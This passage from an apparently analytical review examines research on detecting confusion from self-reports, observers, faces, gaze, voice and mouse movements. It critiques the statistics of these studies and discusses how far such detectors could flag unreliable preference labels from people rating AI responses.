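The observers' labels and the pupils' own labels came from different moments, so they don't show that observers miss half of all confusion. The game sent nearly all of its texts when a pupil reached a milestone in the story, while the observers went round the room. Milestones may have been unusually confusing, or may have come just after a pupil had worked something out. On average, each pupil was observed 14 times and answered fewer than five texts, so few of the labels can have coincided. The study also has no kappa between observers, because the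 two never watched the same pupil at the same time.

The raw labels could not be matched directly, so the researchers trained one confusion detector on the self-reports and another on the observations. Both used records of what pupils did in the game, such as how long they read or tested hypotheses. The researchers then ran both detectors on the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds. The detectors' outputs had a correlation of 0.01, which means almost no relationship.

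The correlation of 0.01 is between the detectors' outputs, not between the pupils' and observers' own labels. It could be low even if those labels agreed, because each detector had an AUC of only 0.67. Suppose that pupils and observers had agreed on every label, that each detector's output had a correlation of 0.2 with those labels, and that the two detectors made unrelated errors. Their outputs would then have a correlation of only 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). In practice, two detectors trained on identical labels from the same game records would probably share many errors and correlate more strongly. So 0.01 is some evidence that the two sources differ, but it does not show that pupils and observers agreed no better than chance.

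Two correlations between different states were weak but larger than the 0.01 correlation between the two detectors' readings of confusion. When the self-report detector indicated confusion, the observation detector tended to indicate concentration (0.20). When the self-report detector indicated boredom, the observation detector tended to indicate confusion (0.17). Zambrano and colleagues suggest that an interested pupil may feel confused while looking absorbed, and that a pupil who has lost interest may look confused but report boredom.

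### Does induced confusion appear in self-reports?

Neither comparison had an independent way of knowing when someone was confused. Experiments that induce confusion come closer, because researchers can check which measures change when they do so. *Detecting Interlocutor Confusion in Situated Human-Avatar Dialogue* (Li, Kelleher and Ross, 2022) took this approach with 19 people, who video-called from home to talk to an animated character that a researcher secretly controlled.

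Each participant answered a logic question, a word problem and a maths question, some in a confusing version and some in a straightforward one. In one confusing problem, participants were told that a playground held 66 people, including 28 girls, as well as boys and teachers, and were asked for the number of teachers, which can't be worked out from that information. In other confusing dialogues, the character gave negative feedback on correct answers. After the whole conversation, participants rated the tasks on a five-point scale.

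Participants rated their confusion at 3.50 on average for the confusing dialogues and 2.97 for the straightforward ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.21). However, software analysis of the video showed significant differences in facial emotion, head position and gaze. The software classed the facial expression as angry, disgusted, fearful or sad in about 35% of frames from the confusing dialogues, compared with 24% from the straightforward ones. Li and colleagues concluded that participants "are not always aware they are confused".

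The statistics do not support that conclusion. The self-report test compared 19 scores in one condition with 19 in the other. If confusion raised self-reports by the amount observed, a test of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different people, although everyone had taken part in both conditions. Comparing each person's two scores would probably have been more sensitive.

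The tests on the video had the opposite problem. They had between 703 and 728 degrees of freedom, which would mean roughly that many independent observations in each comparison, but there were only 19 participants. Frames of the same face are not independent, because a person who happened to look gloomy during one dialogue would supply dozens of gloomy frames.

Comparing the differences in standard deviations is fairer, because their size then does not grow with the number of frames. The t-statistic measures how clearly a difference stands out from chance variation. The last column below shows what it would be if every measure had the same means and spread but only 19 values per condition. It would need to exceed about 2 to be significant.

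| Measure | Difference in standard deviations | Published t | t with 19 values per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confusion | 0.42 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Facial emotion | 0.37 | 5.05 | 1.1 |
| Head position | 0.50 | 6.61 | 1.5 |
| Gaze | 0.21 | 2.58 | 0.6 |

On this basis, self-reports responded about as strongly as the face and head, and more strongly than gaze. The last column understates how strongly the video measures responded, because averaging many frames per person would reduce the random variation. The right values probably lie between the last two columns. Even so, there is no good evidence here that faces showed confusion that participants had failed to notice.

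The results for the individual tasks also weaken the claim. On the maths question, self-reported confusion was significantly higher for the confusing version (4.38 against 3.00), but on the word problems it was almost identical (3.09 and 3.10). Participants may have been confused by the word problems without realising it, or the problems may not have confused them. An unhappy face does not show which explanation is right, because someone whose correct answer meets with disapproval might look unhappy without being confused.

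Two members of the group later ran a larger experiment with a humanoid robot, Pepper, which a researcher again secretly controlled. In *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction* (Li and Ross, 2023), 81 people stood in front of the robot and worked through eight word problems, first four straightforward ones and then four confusing ones. Half the participants could get help from the robot with the confusing problems, and the other half heard the question repeated until they wanted to give up. This time everyone rated their confusion in a short break after each dialogue.

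This time, participants reported much more confusion on the confusing problems. In the group without help, the median rating rose from 1 to 4 on the five-point scale. In the group with help, the average rating was 1.50 for the straightforward problems and 3.79 for the confusing ones, then fell to 2.68 after the robot helped. Li and Ross concluded that participants were well aware of their confusion, the opposite of the earlier finding.

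Most of the visual differences were small. In the group without help, average gaze angles differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation between confusing and straightforward dialogues, and head angles by 0.03. People's heads were turned or tilted less during confusing dialogues in the avatar study, but slightly more in the robot study, so a detector based on head angle in the avatar study would have tended to give the wrong label in the robot study. Participants stayed silent longer before answering confusing questions, by roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation in the group without help, but people also pause over hard questions that they understand.

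In the robot study, the confusing problems always came last, so tiredness or boredom could have affected both faces and ratings. Participants also answered the same question about confusion eight times, and may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. When asked afterwards how far they had understood the study's purpose, they averaged 3.86 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, which is close to undecided, so some may have guessed correctly.

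The two studies also differed in sample size, in the problems and in whether participants talked to a screen or a robot, so it is unclear which change made self-reports work better. Timing is a plausible explanation, because people asked straight after each dialogue have only one fresh experience to report, rather than three to separate at the end. If so, asking raters after each comparison would work better than asking at the end of a shift, unless the question becomes so tedious that they stop reading it.

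### Two ways to read the disagreement

These results may mean that at least one source is wrong, in which case researchers should find the more accurate one and train detectors on it. Learners in the experiments with disagreeing characters were reluctant to admit confusion, which is a reason to doubt self-report. The coders who saw short clips often could not recognise confusion even in moments that two trained judges had agreed on, which is a reason to doubt observers without context. Graesser and colleagues said they did not know whether to treat the learner or the expert as the standard. They thought that learners might be better judges of some emotions and experts of others, and that a combined score might be the most defensible.

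Zambrano and colleagues prefer a second reading, that both sources can be right because each captures a different part of the state. Observers see what a person displays at a given moment. Self-reports also reflect how the person interprets the experience, including how interested they are and whether they expect to succeed. For example, a rater who has given up on a dense explanation might frown at it but report boredom, and both the frown and the report could accurately reflect her state.

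Some of their data fit this reading. Pupils with more clips that both detectors labelled as confused tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.40. For clips that the self-report detector labelled as confused and the observation detector as concentrating, the correlation with learning was 0.11 and not significant. Confusion that pupils both feel and show may therefore be more harmful than confusion they feel while still absorbed in the task. But the first result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it was one of 24 correlations in that analysis, only 20 pupils had any clips of that kind, and the main analysis had learning gains for only 46 pupils.

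The second reading is also hard to disprove, because any disagreement could count as two views of one state, even though two sources that were mostly noise would disagree just as much. To show that both sources carry information, researchers would need an outcome that neither defines, such as whether raters reverse their preferences once someone explains the responses. If self-reports and observations each help predict reversals when the other is already known, both are worth having. If one adds nothing, the first reading is closer to the truth, at least for this purpose.

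The choice between self-reports and observers greatly affects how many labels are flagged. Suppose that raters report confusion on 13.4% of 1,000 preference labels and observers mark it on 6.6%, as in the classroom, and that the two are statistically independent. A developer would flag 134 labels using self-reports alone, 66 using observers alone, about 191 by accepting either source, and about 9 by requiring both.

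## Detecting confusion from face, voice, gaze and words

Automatic confusion detectors are trained on moments that people have labelled for confusion. They learn which measurements of a person's face, voice, gaze and words go with confusion. In natural settings, most of these detectors beat chance by a modest margin, and one did no better than chance.

### From a recording to a confusion score

In *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2024) built a detector that uses face, voice, gaze and words. They recorded 38 children, aged 8 to 12, working in pairs on programming tasks. A laptop camera filmed both faces, and each child wore a headset with a microphone. A company could record raters in much the same way.

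Software first has to find the face in each frame of the video. OpenFace, the program Ma and colleagues used, then estimates the head's position and direction, where the eyes are looking, and which *action units* (AUs) are active. Action units are the numbered muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding System. For example, AU4 lowers the brow and AU7 tightens the eyelids. OpenFace rates the strength of 17 units from 0 to 5 and marks 18 as present or absent.

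Another program, openSMILE, cuts the sound into 20-millisecond slices and measures features such as loudness, pitch and how unsteady each is. A speech recogniser transcribes the words. Some researchers also count hesitations. In *Multimodal Modeling of Task-Mediated Confusion*, Mince, Rhomberg and colleagues (2022) counted any silence of about 0.4 seconds or more within an utterance as a pause.

Six seconds of video at 30 frames per second give 180 readings for every action unit, so researchers summarise them over a *window*. In *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, Bosch, Chen and colleagues used windows of 3 to 12 seconds that ended when an observer recorded a label. For each action unit, they kept the maximum, median and standard deviation. If the quicksort rater gave one brief frown before choosing, her maximum for AU4 would be high and her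 median low.

A *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples, turns these summaries into a confusion score. When confusion is rare, a classifier can be right most of the time by never predicting it. Ma and colleagues therefore added artificial examples of confusion to the training data until the categories were about equal in size, but tested the classifier on data that kept the natural proportions.

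Researchers can train a single classifier on the measurements from all the channels, or train one classifier per channel and combine the scores. The second method still works when a hand covers the face, because it can use the scores from the other channels.

Researchers should test the detector on people it has not seen. If clips of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the detector may learn to recognise people who were often confused instead of learning what confusion looks like. Bosch and colleagues left out one pupil at a time, training on the rest and testing on that pupil. A company would want the same test, because most of its raters would not have supplied any confusion labels for training.

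### The lowered brow and the tightened eyelid

The best-known facial signs of confusion come from AutoTutor sessions. McDaniel and colleagues took 212 clips from just before moments that two trained judges had given the same emotion label. Two other people, who did not know the labels, coded every relevant action unit in each clip. AU4 correlated with confusion at 0.46 for one coder and 0.42 for the other, and AU7 at 0.16 and 0.28.

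The tightened eyelid is a poor sign by itself because it correlated about as strongly with delight (0.24 and 0.18) as with confusion, as one would expect if people narrow their eyes when they smile. The lowered brow (AU4) looks more specific, since it had no positive correlation with any other state in the study. However, McDaniel and colleagues left out flow, or absorption in the task, because it was rare among the moments that labellers chose to mark. They compared confusion only with boredom, delight, frustration and neutral, so they did not test whether AU4 can distinguish confusion from concentration, which also lowers the brow.

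The correlations may also be inflated because the judges had trained in facial coding and may have used a lowered brow to decide who was confused.

Studies disagree about the rest of the face. In McDaniel and colleagues' clips, confused learners pulled up the corners of their mouths less than others did. In the earlier study in which students named their emotions aloud, pulling up the corners of the mouth went with more confusion, and Ma and colleagues list it among the distinctive signs of confusion. Mince and colleagues found that the movements that differed most between "very confused" and "not confused" were raised brows, raised upper eyelids, stretched lips and a dropped jaw, which look more like surprise than a frown. Their participants labelled their own confusion and were talking to a partner, which moves the mouth. A detector trained on one of these groups might rely on the wrong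 movements in another.

McDaniel and colleagues also used the action units to identify the emotion in each clip. They got 49% right, against a base rate of 21%, with a kappa of 0.41 for confusion and about zero for frustration. But people had coded the faces by hand, and the researchers don't describe testing on learners left out of the analysis, so an automatic detector would probably do worse with new people.

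### Accuracy in lessons and conversations

D'Mello and Graesser built an early emotion detector that used learners' posture, hand-coded facial features and conversation with a tutoring program. Bosch and colleagues report that, with labels every 20 seconds, its kappa was 0.22 for the best single channel and 0.29 for the best combination. At moments that labellers chose to mark, the figures were 0.37 and 0.39. These kappas cover all the emotions together, so accuracy for confusion alone could differ. A kappa of 0.29 may be close to the most that such labels allow, since AutoTutor's two trained judges agreed at only 0.31 at the 20-second stops.

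Bosch and colleagues used $30 webcams to film 137 pupils playing a physics game in an ordinary school. Trained observers labelled the pupils live and coded only 2.3% of 1,838 observations, or about 42, as confusion. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On cases with both face and game-log data, the AUC for confusion was 0.573 from the face, 0.600 from logs of what pupils did in the game, and 0.663 from a single classifier that used both. Combining the scores of separate face and log classifiers gave 0.596.

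The ranking of these four figures is uncertain. If confusion was as common in this subset as overall, the subset contained about 28 confused cases, which gives an AUC near 0.6 a standard error of roughly 0.06. Bosch and colleagues also tried 14 kinds of classifier with various settings and reported the best results, which tends to inflate all four figures.

In Ma and colleagues' study of children programming in pairs, annotators read transcripts and labeled remarks such as "I'm confused" and "I don't know" as confusion. These remarks made up 4.7% of the 9,943 utterances. The researchers measured detection accuracy with the *F1 score*, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity that is high only when both are high. A detector that flagged every utterance would have an F1 of 0.09.

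| Signal | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 for confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gaze direction | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Best voice features | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Best word features | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Facial action units | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Face, voice and words combined | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Faces did better than words even though the labels were based on words, probably because the detector didn't use the annotators' transcripts. It used automatic transcripts from a noisy classroom, where the best speech recogniser had a word error rate of 78%. Words would probably do much better in a quiet room. The results for the combined detector are approximate, because a separate count of its errors implies a sensitivity of 0.86 instead of 0.69.

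These labels also leave out children who were puzzled but said nothing. This limits how far the study applies to raters, who normally say nothing when they are confused.

Mince and colleagues instead used participants' own labels. Twenty people worked in pairs over Zoom on three tasks, one of which was to find a meeting time in two calendars with no free time in common. Afterwards they watched the recordings and rated how confused they had been on a four-level scale, updating the rating whenever they noticed a change. The researchers trained separate neural networks on the video, sound and words. Video alone predicted the ratings best, better than all three together, and sound did worst. Participants paused more and asked more questions when they were very confused, but the measured features of their voices hardly changed.

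Mince and colleagues based this ordering on tests with only two people. Their video network soon began to memorise the other 18, and they used results from the same two people to decide when to stop training. Even so, in both their study and Ma and colleagues', the face was more informative about confusion than the sound of the voice.

### People reading in silence

In the experiment closest to a rater's work, Chen, Bosch and D'Mello filmed 88 students as they studied texts and diagrams about a toaster, a lock and two other devices (*Video-Based Affect Detection in Noninteractive Learning Environments*, 2015). The students studied for two minutes at a time, then rated their confusion from 1 to 6. They turned no pages and received no feedback, so the researchers had no clicks to analyse and no event to show when confusion might have begun.

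Chen and colleagues therefore had to guess which parts of each video to analyze. They took windows of eight lengths, from 2 to 30 seconds, near the beginning, middle and end of each video. They summarized the action units in each window and used these summaries to separate students with high ratings from those with low ratings. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.637 on students who were not in its training data.

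That result probably overstates how well the method would work on raters. The researchers tried eight lengths, three positions and 15 classifiers, and reported the best-performing combination. They also removed every video with the middle rating of 2, so the detector only had to distinguish students who reported almost no confusion from those who gave 3 or more. Mild confusion in raters would be harder to detect.

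We can convert such an AUC into a number of correctly flagged labels using the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 labels came from confused raters and 180 flags were false. This assumes that the scores of confused and unconfused raters both follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Detector | AUC | Confused raters flagged, of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 20 | 10% |
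| Bosch and colleagues, face | 0.573 | 28 | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues, face | 0.637 | 36 | 17% |
| Bosch and colleagues, face and game logs | 0.663 | 40 | 18% |
| The detector in the original example | 0.83 | 70 | 28% |

With a detector as good as Chen and colleagues', about five flags in six would fall on raters who were not confused.

The detector also worked best on a window near the beginning of the two minutes. Chen and colleagues suggest that a student's first impression of how hard a text is may last until the end. This is a problem for a confusion flag, because a frown in the first 20 seconds cannot show whether the rater was still confused when she chose.

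### When people show nothing

A detector may perform poorly because it misses signs that are there or because there are few signs to find. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the second problem is common. Forty people each had six scripted conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much, left something out or made an irrelevant comment. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. They reported a mistake in 27% of 2,600 exchanges.

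The detector used the three moments with the most facial movement in each exchange to predict the button press. The best of several versions had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

They then showed 20 of the clips, without sound, to 17 people who knew nothing about the study. These viewers classified 56% correctly, but answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, because 14 of the clips contained no mistake. The viewers agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict (multi-rater kappa = −0.01). Participants had often noticed a mistake without showing it in a way that strangers could recognise.

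Janssens and colleagues also tested their method on 139 short internet clips, chosen because the people in them looked either obviously confused or neutral, and got an AUC of 0.78. They take this to mean that the method works when confusion is visible. The evidence is weak, because the test set had only about 28 clips and the detector's 70% accuracy was the same as it would have got by calling every clip confused. Flaws in the method may therefore partly explain why it failed on real conversations, though they cannot explain why human viewers failed too.

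The button also recorded when people noticed a mistake, not when they were confused, and a person can recognise an irrelevant comment about a recipe as a mistake without being puzzled by it. The study therefore shows that people can hide, or simply not express, their reaction to an error, but it doesn't show how often confused people do the same.

Detection worked better in an older experiment. *Detecting communication errors from visual cues during the system's conversational turn* (Wang, Demirdjian and Darrell, 2007) used videos of nine people listening to an automated train-booking service repeat their details back to them, sometimes incorrectly. From the listeners' head and face movements, a detector identified these errors better than chance and about as well as four human observers did. The callers might have reacted more visibly than the people with the robot because they had to correct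 a wrong destination, whereas nothing depended on the robot's mistakes about recipes. Raters seem closer to the people with the robot, since a rating form doesn't respond to facial expressions and raters have nobody to persuade.

### What gaze adds

Eye movements seem promising for detecting confusion during silent reading because reading requires them. *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025) starts from the finding that people look longer at words they have trouble identifying. Gaze alone is a rough guide, and earlier detectors of unknown words improved when researchers added each word's length and rarity.

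The software must also match each glance to the right word, which is hard with an ordinary webcam. If a rater sits 60 centimetres from the screen, a 3-degree error in gaze direction moves the estimated point by about 3 centimetres, or several lines of text. A webcam might still show which of two side-by-side responses a rater is looking at, but not which step of an explanation confuses her.

Even precise gaze tracking would not show what the rater is thinking. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI assistant that tracked where people looked and offered help when it inferred that they needed it. Several participants reported that it mistook rereading, skimming and cross-checking for confusion. Preference raters have to cross-check, because comparing two responses requires looking back and forth between them. Some participants also said that they had trouble with a relationship between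 ideas rather than with the term they had looked at. The quicksort rater might look at the word "pass" for a long time, knowing what it means but not seeing why splitting off one item at a time is slow.

Research on how well listeners follow an explanation comes closer to measuring comprehension failure itself. In MUNDEX, a collection of German recordings, one person teaches another a board game. Afterwards, both watch the video and mark where the learner understood, partly understood, did not understand or misunderstood. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) analysed 26 of these lessons. When the learner understood, the explainer looked more at the game materials and the two looked less at each other.

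The relationship was weak. A classifier that used gaze to separate "understood" from everything else had an average F1 of 0.564 over the two categories, compared with 0.544 for a classifier given only whether the explainer or the learner had supplied the label. Gaze was more closely related to the explainers' judgements than to the learners' own, and after correction for the number of tests, only the explainers' judgements had any significant relationship with gaze. Explainers could see where learners were looking, so they may have partly based their judgements on gaze.

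Most of this signal would disappear in rating work, because it consists of looking at another person. Li and colleagues also studied the MapTask recordings, in which one person directs another around a map. Several gaze measures were associated with whether both partners had the same landmark in mind when they could see each other, but none were when they could not. The difference between the two conditions was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that the signal depends on seeing a partner.

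The wording of an explanation can also help predict whether a learner understands it. *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues* (2026) tests whether MUNDEX learners' own reports of understanding depend on how unpredictable the explainer's words are, how complex the sentences are, and how much the learner's gaze varies. Li and colleagues report that adding these cues to other features of the text improved predictions.

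A developer could use the part about wording without filming anyone, since it already has the text of both responses. But a score for difficult wording would be the same for every rater because it depends only on the response, so it would flag an experienced programmer's label along with a novice's.

### Testing multimodal language models

Developers could also skip training and use a general-purpose AI model that accepts video. *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller open model Qwen3-VL-4B, on webcam footage of online learners. The models received instructions but no examples. On 450 two-second clips, half of them showing confusion, Gemini was right 80% of the time and Qwen 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

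These are among the best results for confusion in unstaged video, but the way the researchers chose the clips made the task easier. To find rare moments of confusion in thousands of clips, they first kept those that Qwen labeled as confused, then those that Gemini also labeled as confused. Two researchers and two experts in facial expression narrowed these down to 224. The test therefore excluded confusion that both models missed. For most of the unconfused half, the researchers picked clips with none of the usual signs of confusion, such as a lowered brow or a hand on the chin. These clips left out people who frown in concentration, whom a detector is most likely to misclassify.

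The experts judged what was visible, and nobody asked the learners how they had felt. Gemini's 80% accuracy therefore means that, in clear cases, it usually agrees with experts about who looks confused.

Dong and colleagues also ran both models on ten unedited five-minute videos. Annotators had marked 101 episodes of confusion in them, and Gemini reported 201. Even when a slight overlap in time counted as a match, only 38% of Gemini's episodes were correct, though it found 76% of those the annotators had marked. Qwen reported fewer episodes, of which 45% were correct, and found 53% of the marked ones.

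Confusion was also far more common in these videos than it is likely to be among raters. The published scores imply that annotators marked about 53% of the footage as confused, and that Gemini wrongly flagged about 28% of the two-second clips in the rest. At the same error rate, if a rater spent two minutes on a pair of responses and was never confused, Gemini would still flag about 17 of the 60 clips. A company would need a rule for turning these flags into one decision per label, such as flagging a label only if the rater looks confused more than half the time, and would have to test that rule on raters.

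Neither model was the most capable of its kind, so stronger ones may well do better, especially at judging where an episode begins and ends, though they would still depend on confusion being visible on the face.

### Applying the methods to raters

Raters mostly read in silence, so a detector would have no speech to analyse. Losing the sound of the voice may not matter much, since it was of little use in the two studies that tested it separately, but losing the words could matter more. A company could ask raters to think aloud or explain each choice, then look for pauses, questions and remarks such as "I don't know". This would slow the work, and having to give reasons might change which response a rater prefers. If raters have to speak or type anyway, it would be simpler to ask whether they understood both responses.

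Face-based detectors often have no usable view of the face. Chen and colleagues discarded around 30% of their windows, mostly because students had put a hand to their face, and Bosch and colleagues could not use the face in 35% of cases. Dong and colleagues list touching the chin, pressing the forehead and covering the mouth as possible signs of confusion. If confused people do these things more often, the detector will tend to lose data on the raters it is meant to find. Bosch and colleagues used game logs when the face was unavailable, which raised coverage to 98% of cases, but the AUC for confusion was then only 0.585. A rating tool could keep similar logs of clicks and timing.

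Raters do the same task for hours, unlike most of the people in these studies, so a company could learn how each rater's face normally looks while reading and look for departures from it. Chen and colleagues adjusted each student's action units to that student's own average, which allows for differences in resting faces, but they had at most 16 minutes of video per student. A rater who makes hundreds of comparisons would provide a much better baseline.

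## Signals recorded from people while they compare AI responses

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on data from students or from people in conversation. A few researchers have instead recorded mouse movements, gaze, response times and, in one experiment, brain activity while people compared AI responses. None of these researchers set out to detect confusion, so how useful their results are for finding unreliable labels depends on what each signal predicted.

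Some signals predict the rater's *choice*. Such a signal might show that the quicksort rater is about to pick Response B even if she understood neither response. Others predict the rater's *confidence*, which is of limited use because people can be sure and wrong, like the man who never suspected a bug. Signals that predict *agreement* with other raters, or the *correctness* of the choice, are more directly relevant to reliability. Agreement is an imperfect guide because differences of taste lower it and raters can share a mistake. None of the researchers who recorded mouse movements, gaze or brain activity tested whether these predicted correctness.

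### Reading patterns and agreement

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of how 300 people read pairs of chatbot responses before choosing the more helpful one. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The screen blurred all the text, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and software logged every movement.

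The three raters often disagreed. The researchers measured this with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and in PreferRead it was 0.25. Participants had no bias towards the first or second response, so two people choosing at random would have disagreed on half the pairs of responses. An alpha of 0.25 therefore means that two raters disagreed on about 37.5% of pairs (0.75 × 50%) and that all three agreed on about 44%, compared with 25% if everyone had guessed.

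De Langis and colleagues then asked whether raters who agreed had read differently from raters who disagreed. Raters re-read in 54% of comparisons, meaning they left the prompt or a response and later came back to it for at least a second. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, but looping, or going back and forth between the two responses, was more common among raters who disagreed. These results are compatible because many people seem to re-read as a final check. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back last to the response they then chose.

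| | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between prompt and responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

The differences in moves and reading time were statistically significant but tiny. The two responses together averaged 272 words, so a difference of 23 milliseconds a word adds up to about six seconds. The number of moves had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the two groups differed by about a seventh of a standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves, a detector that used only the number of moves to pick out disagreements would have an AUC of about 0.54. One that used only reading time would do slightly worse.

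The paper doesn't report how often each group looped or re-read, but its test statistics allow a rough estimate of the differences. If the researchers used all of the roughly 3,000 pairings of raters, looping was about three or four percentage points more common among raters who disagreed, and re-reading was about four to six points more common among those who agreed.

Even these small differences may reflect the responses more than the raters. When two people disagree, the analysis counts both as disagreeing, including the one who judged well. A difficult or evenly matched pair of responses could make everyone read slowly, loop and disagree, without any rater being worse than the others, but a confusion flag has to single out one rater's label. A better test would check whether, on pairs where raters split two to one, the person in the minority looped more than the other two. The researchers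 do not report this, though their data would allow it.

De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. But in their own results, re-reading in general was associated with agreement, so a rule that flagged every rater who went back to a response would tend to flag the more dependable labels. A rule based on looping would be more likely to flag unreliable ones.

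In one example from PreferRead's word-by-word records, the prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other digressed to the uses of mayonnaise, including as a weapon. The rater spent an unusually long time on the weapon remark and then chose that response. She may have been puzzled, amused or both, and the record of where her mouse stopped does not show which. The long pause would still give a developer a reason to recheck the label.

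The records also show that raters often decide before they finish reading. They skipped words mostly near the ends of responses, and skipped more in the response they rejected (22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16). The records look the same whether a rater stops because a response is obviously bad or because it has become too hard to follow. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, mainly to encourage people to read to the end. The answers would also measure comprehension failure directly, but the study did not include any of these questions.

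### Gaze and stated confidence

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a laboratory eye tracker to record where 30 people looked while comparing AI-generated images. Each person compared 60 pairs, for 1,800 comparisons in all. They saw a text prompt with two images side by side, pressed a key to choose one, and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

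The researchers tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest. The best single signal was the number of times a person's gaze switched between the images, with an AUC of 0.70. Response time alone had an AUC of 0.66, and all the gaze measurements together had 0.67. A signal with an AUC of 0.70 would catch about 46% of the uncertain choices at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 20% of the confident ones.

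People who take longer have more time to switch, so the researchers also calculated switches per second. These averaged 0.38 for low-confidence choices, 0.34 for medium and 0.31 for high. Unsure people took longer and also switched between the images more often per second. This fits the looping in PreferRead, although that study measured agreement rather than confidence.

The advantage of gaze over response time is uncertain. The gap between 0.70 and 0.66 comes from 29 people, and the researchers chose switching after trying many measurements. If the advantage is real, an ordinary webcam might be enough to count the switches.

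In the last second or so before a choice, people's gaze also shifted towards the image they were about to choose, until they were looking at it about 80% of the time. This happened at every level of confidence, with no significant differences between levels. Gaze just before a choice may therefore not distinguish a rater who is guessing from one who is convinced.

The study does not show whether low-confidence choices were less reliable. No participant repeated a comparison, and there were no correct answers because participants applied their own standards. At least ten people saw each pair of images, so the researchers could have checked whether frequent switching predicted disagreement, but they report results only for choices and confidence. The study also used images, and a person can see two pictures fully and still be unsure which is nicer. Someone unsure about two explanations of quicksort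 may likewise have understood both, but may instead not have understood them.

### Signals that predict the choice

Other studies tried to predict which response people would choose. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, question chatbots about Wikipedia topics. The researchers chose topics that workers had probably heard of but did not know well. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, workers compared two chatbots' responses side by side while the website recorded their mouse movements and estimated their gaze from a webcam. The researchers call this dataset IFLLM.

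Models given only the question and the responses predicted the workers' choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse measurements and gaze measurements from a webcam raised this to 64%. Accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze measurements and to 61% without the mouse measurements, so the mouse was more useful. Workers had to scroll through long responses, so the mouse measurements showed how far they had read, and people tended to read further into responses they liked.

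The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues ranked the measurements on all the data, including the comparisons they later used as tests, and kept the best 50. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%.

Collecting usable data from webcams was also difficult. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one of the researchers' thresholds for how much of the recorded gaze fell on the responses and how much of the text the worker had viewed. After manually checking the workers' summaries of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 workers, who had supplied 9.4% of the tasks. Workers can fall below these thresholds because of a poor camera or careless reading, so a company that rejected labels on this basis would partly be selecting workers for their equipment.

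Better predictions of choices did not reliably lead to better chatbots. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on different sets of choices, and another AI model scored their responses out of ten. Training on the workers' actual choices improved the average score by 0.11. Training on choices predicted with the help of mouse data improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate, but the improvement fell to 0.19.

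The advantage could come from the mouse data, which may have corrected the workers' mistakes, or from the training method. Each predicted choice came with an estimate of how certain the prediction was, and the researchers used a training method that takes such estimates into account. The workers' own choices had no such estimates, so the researchers trained on them differently.

Longer looking does not always indicate preference. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record 24 people as they read two chatbot responses one after the other and chose between them. Readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. "Rejected" refers to ratings in the older public dataset that the responses came from, not to these 24 people's choices. In the image study, people looked longer at the option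 they chose. The rejected responses may have been harder to read or contained things that did not fit, but the comparison does not show this.

Participants in this study could also skip prompts they lacked the background knowledge to judge, an option similar to the one Google reportedly took away from its contractors. Each person saw up to 45 prompts and had to judge 30, so they could skip up to 15. The researchers did not test whether people's judgements were more reliable than those they would have made on the prompts they skipped. They also recorded *electrodermal activity* (changes in how well the skin conducts electricity that accompany arousal), but did not use it to predict confusion or reliability.

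*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding eye movements to a reward model raised its accuracy by more than ten percent. Software predicted these eye movements from the text, so they are the same for every rater. They may help a reward model process the text, but they cannot show whether a particular rater understood it.

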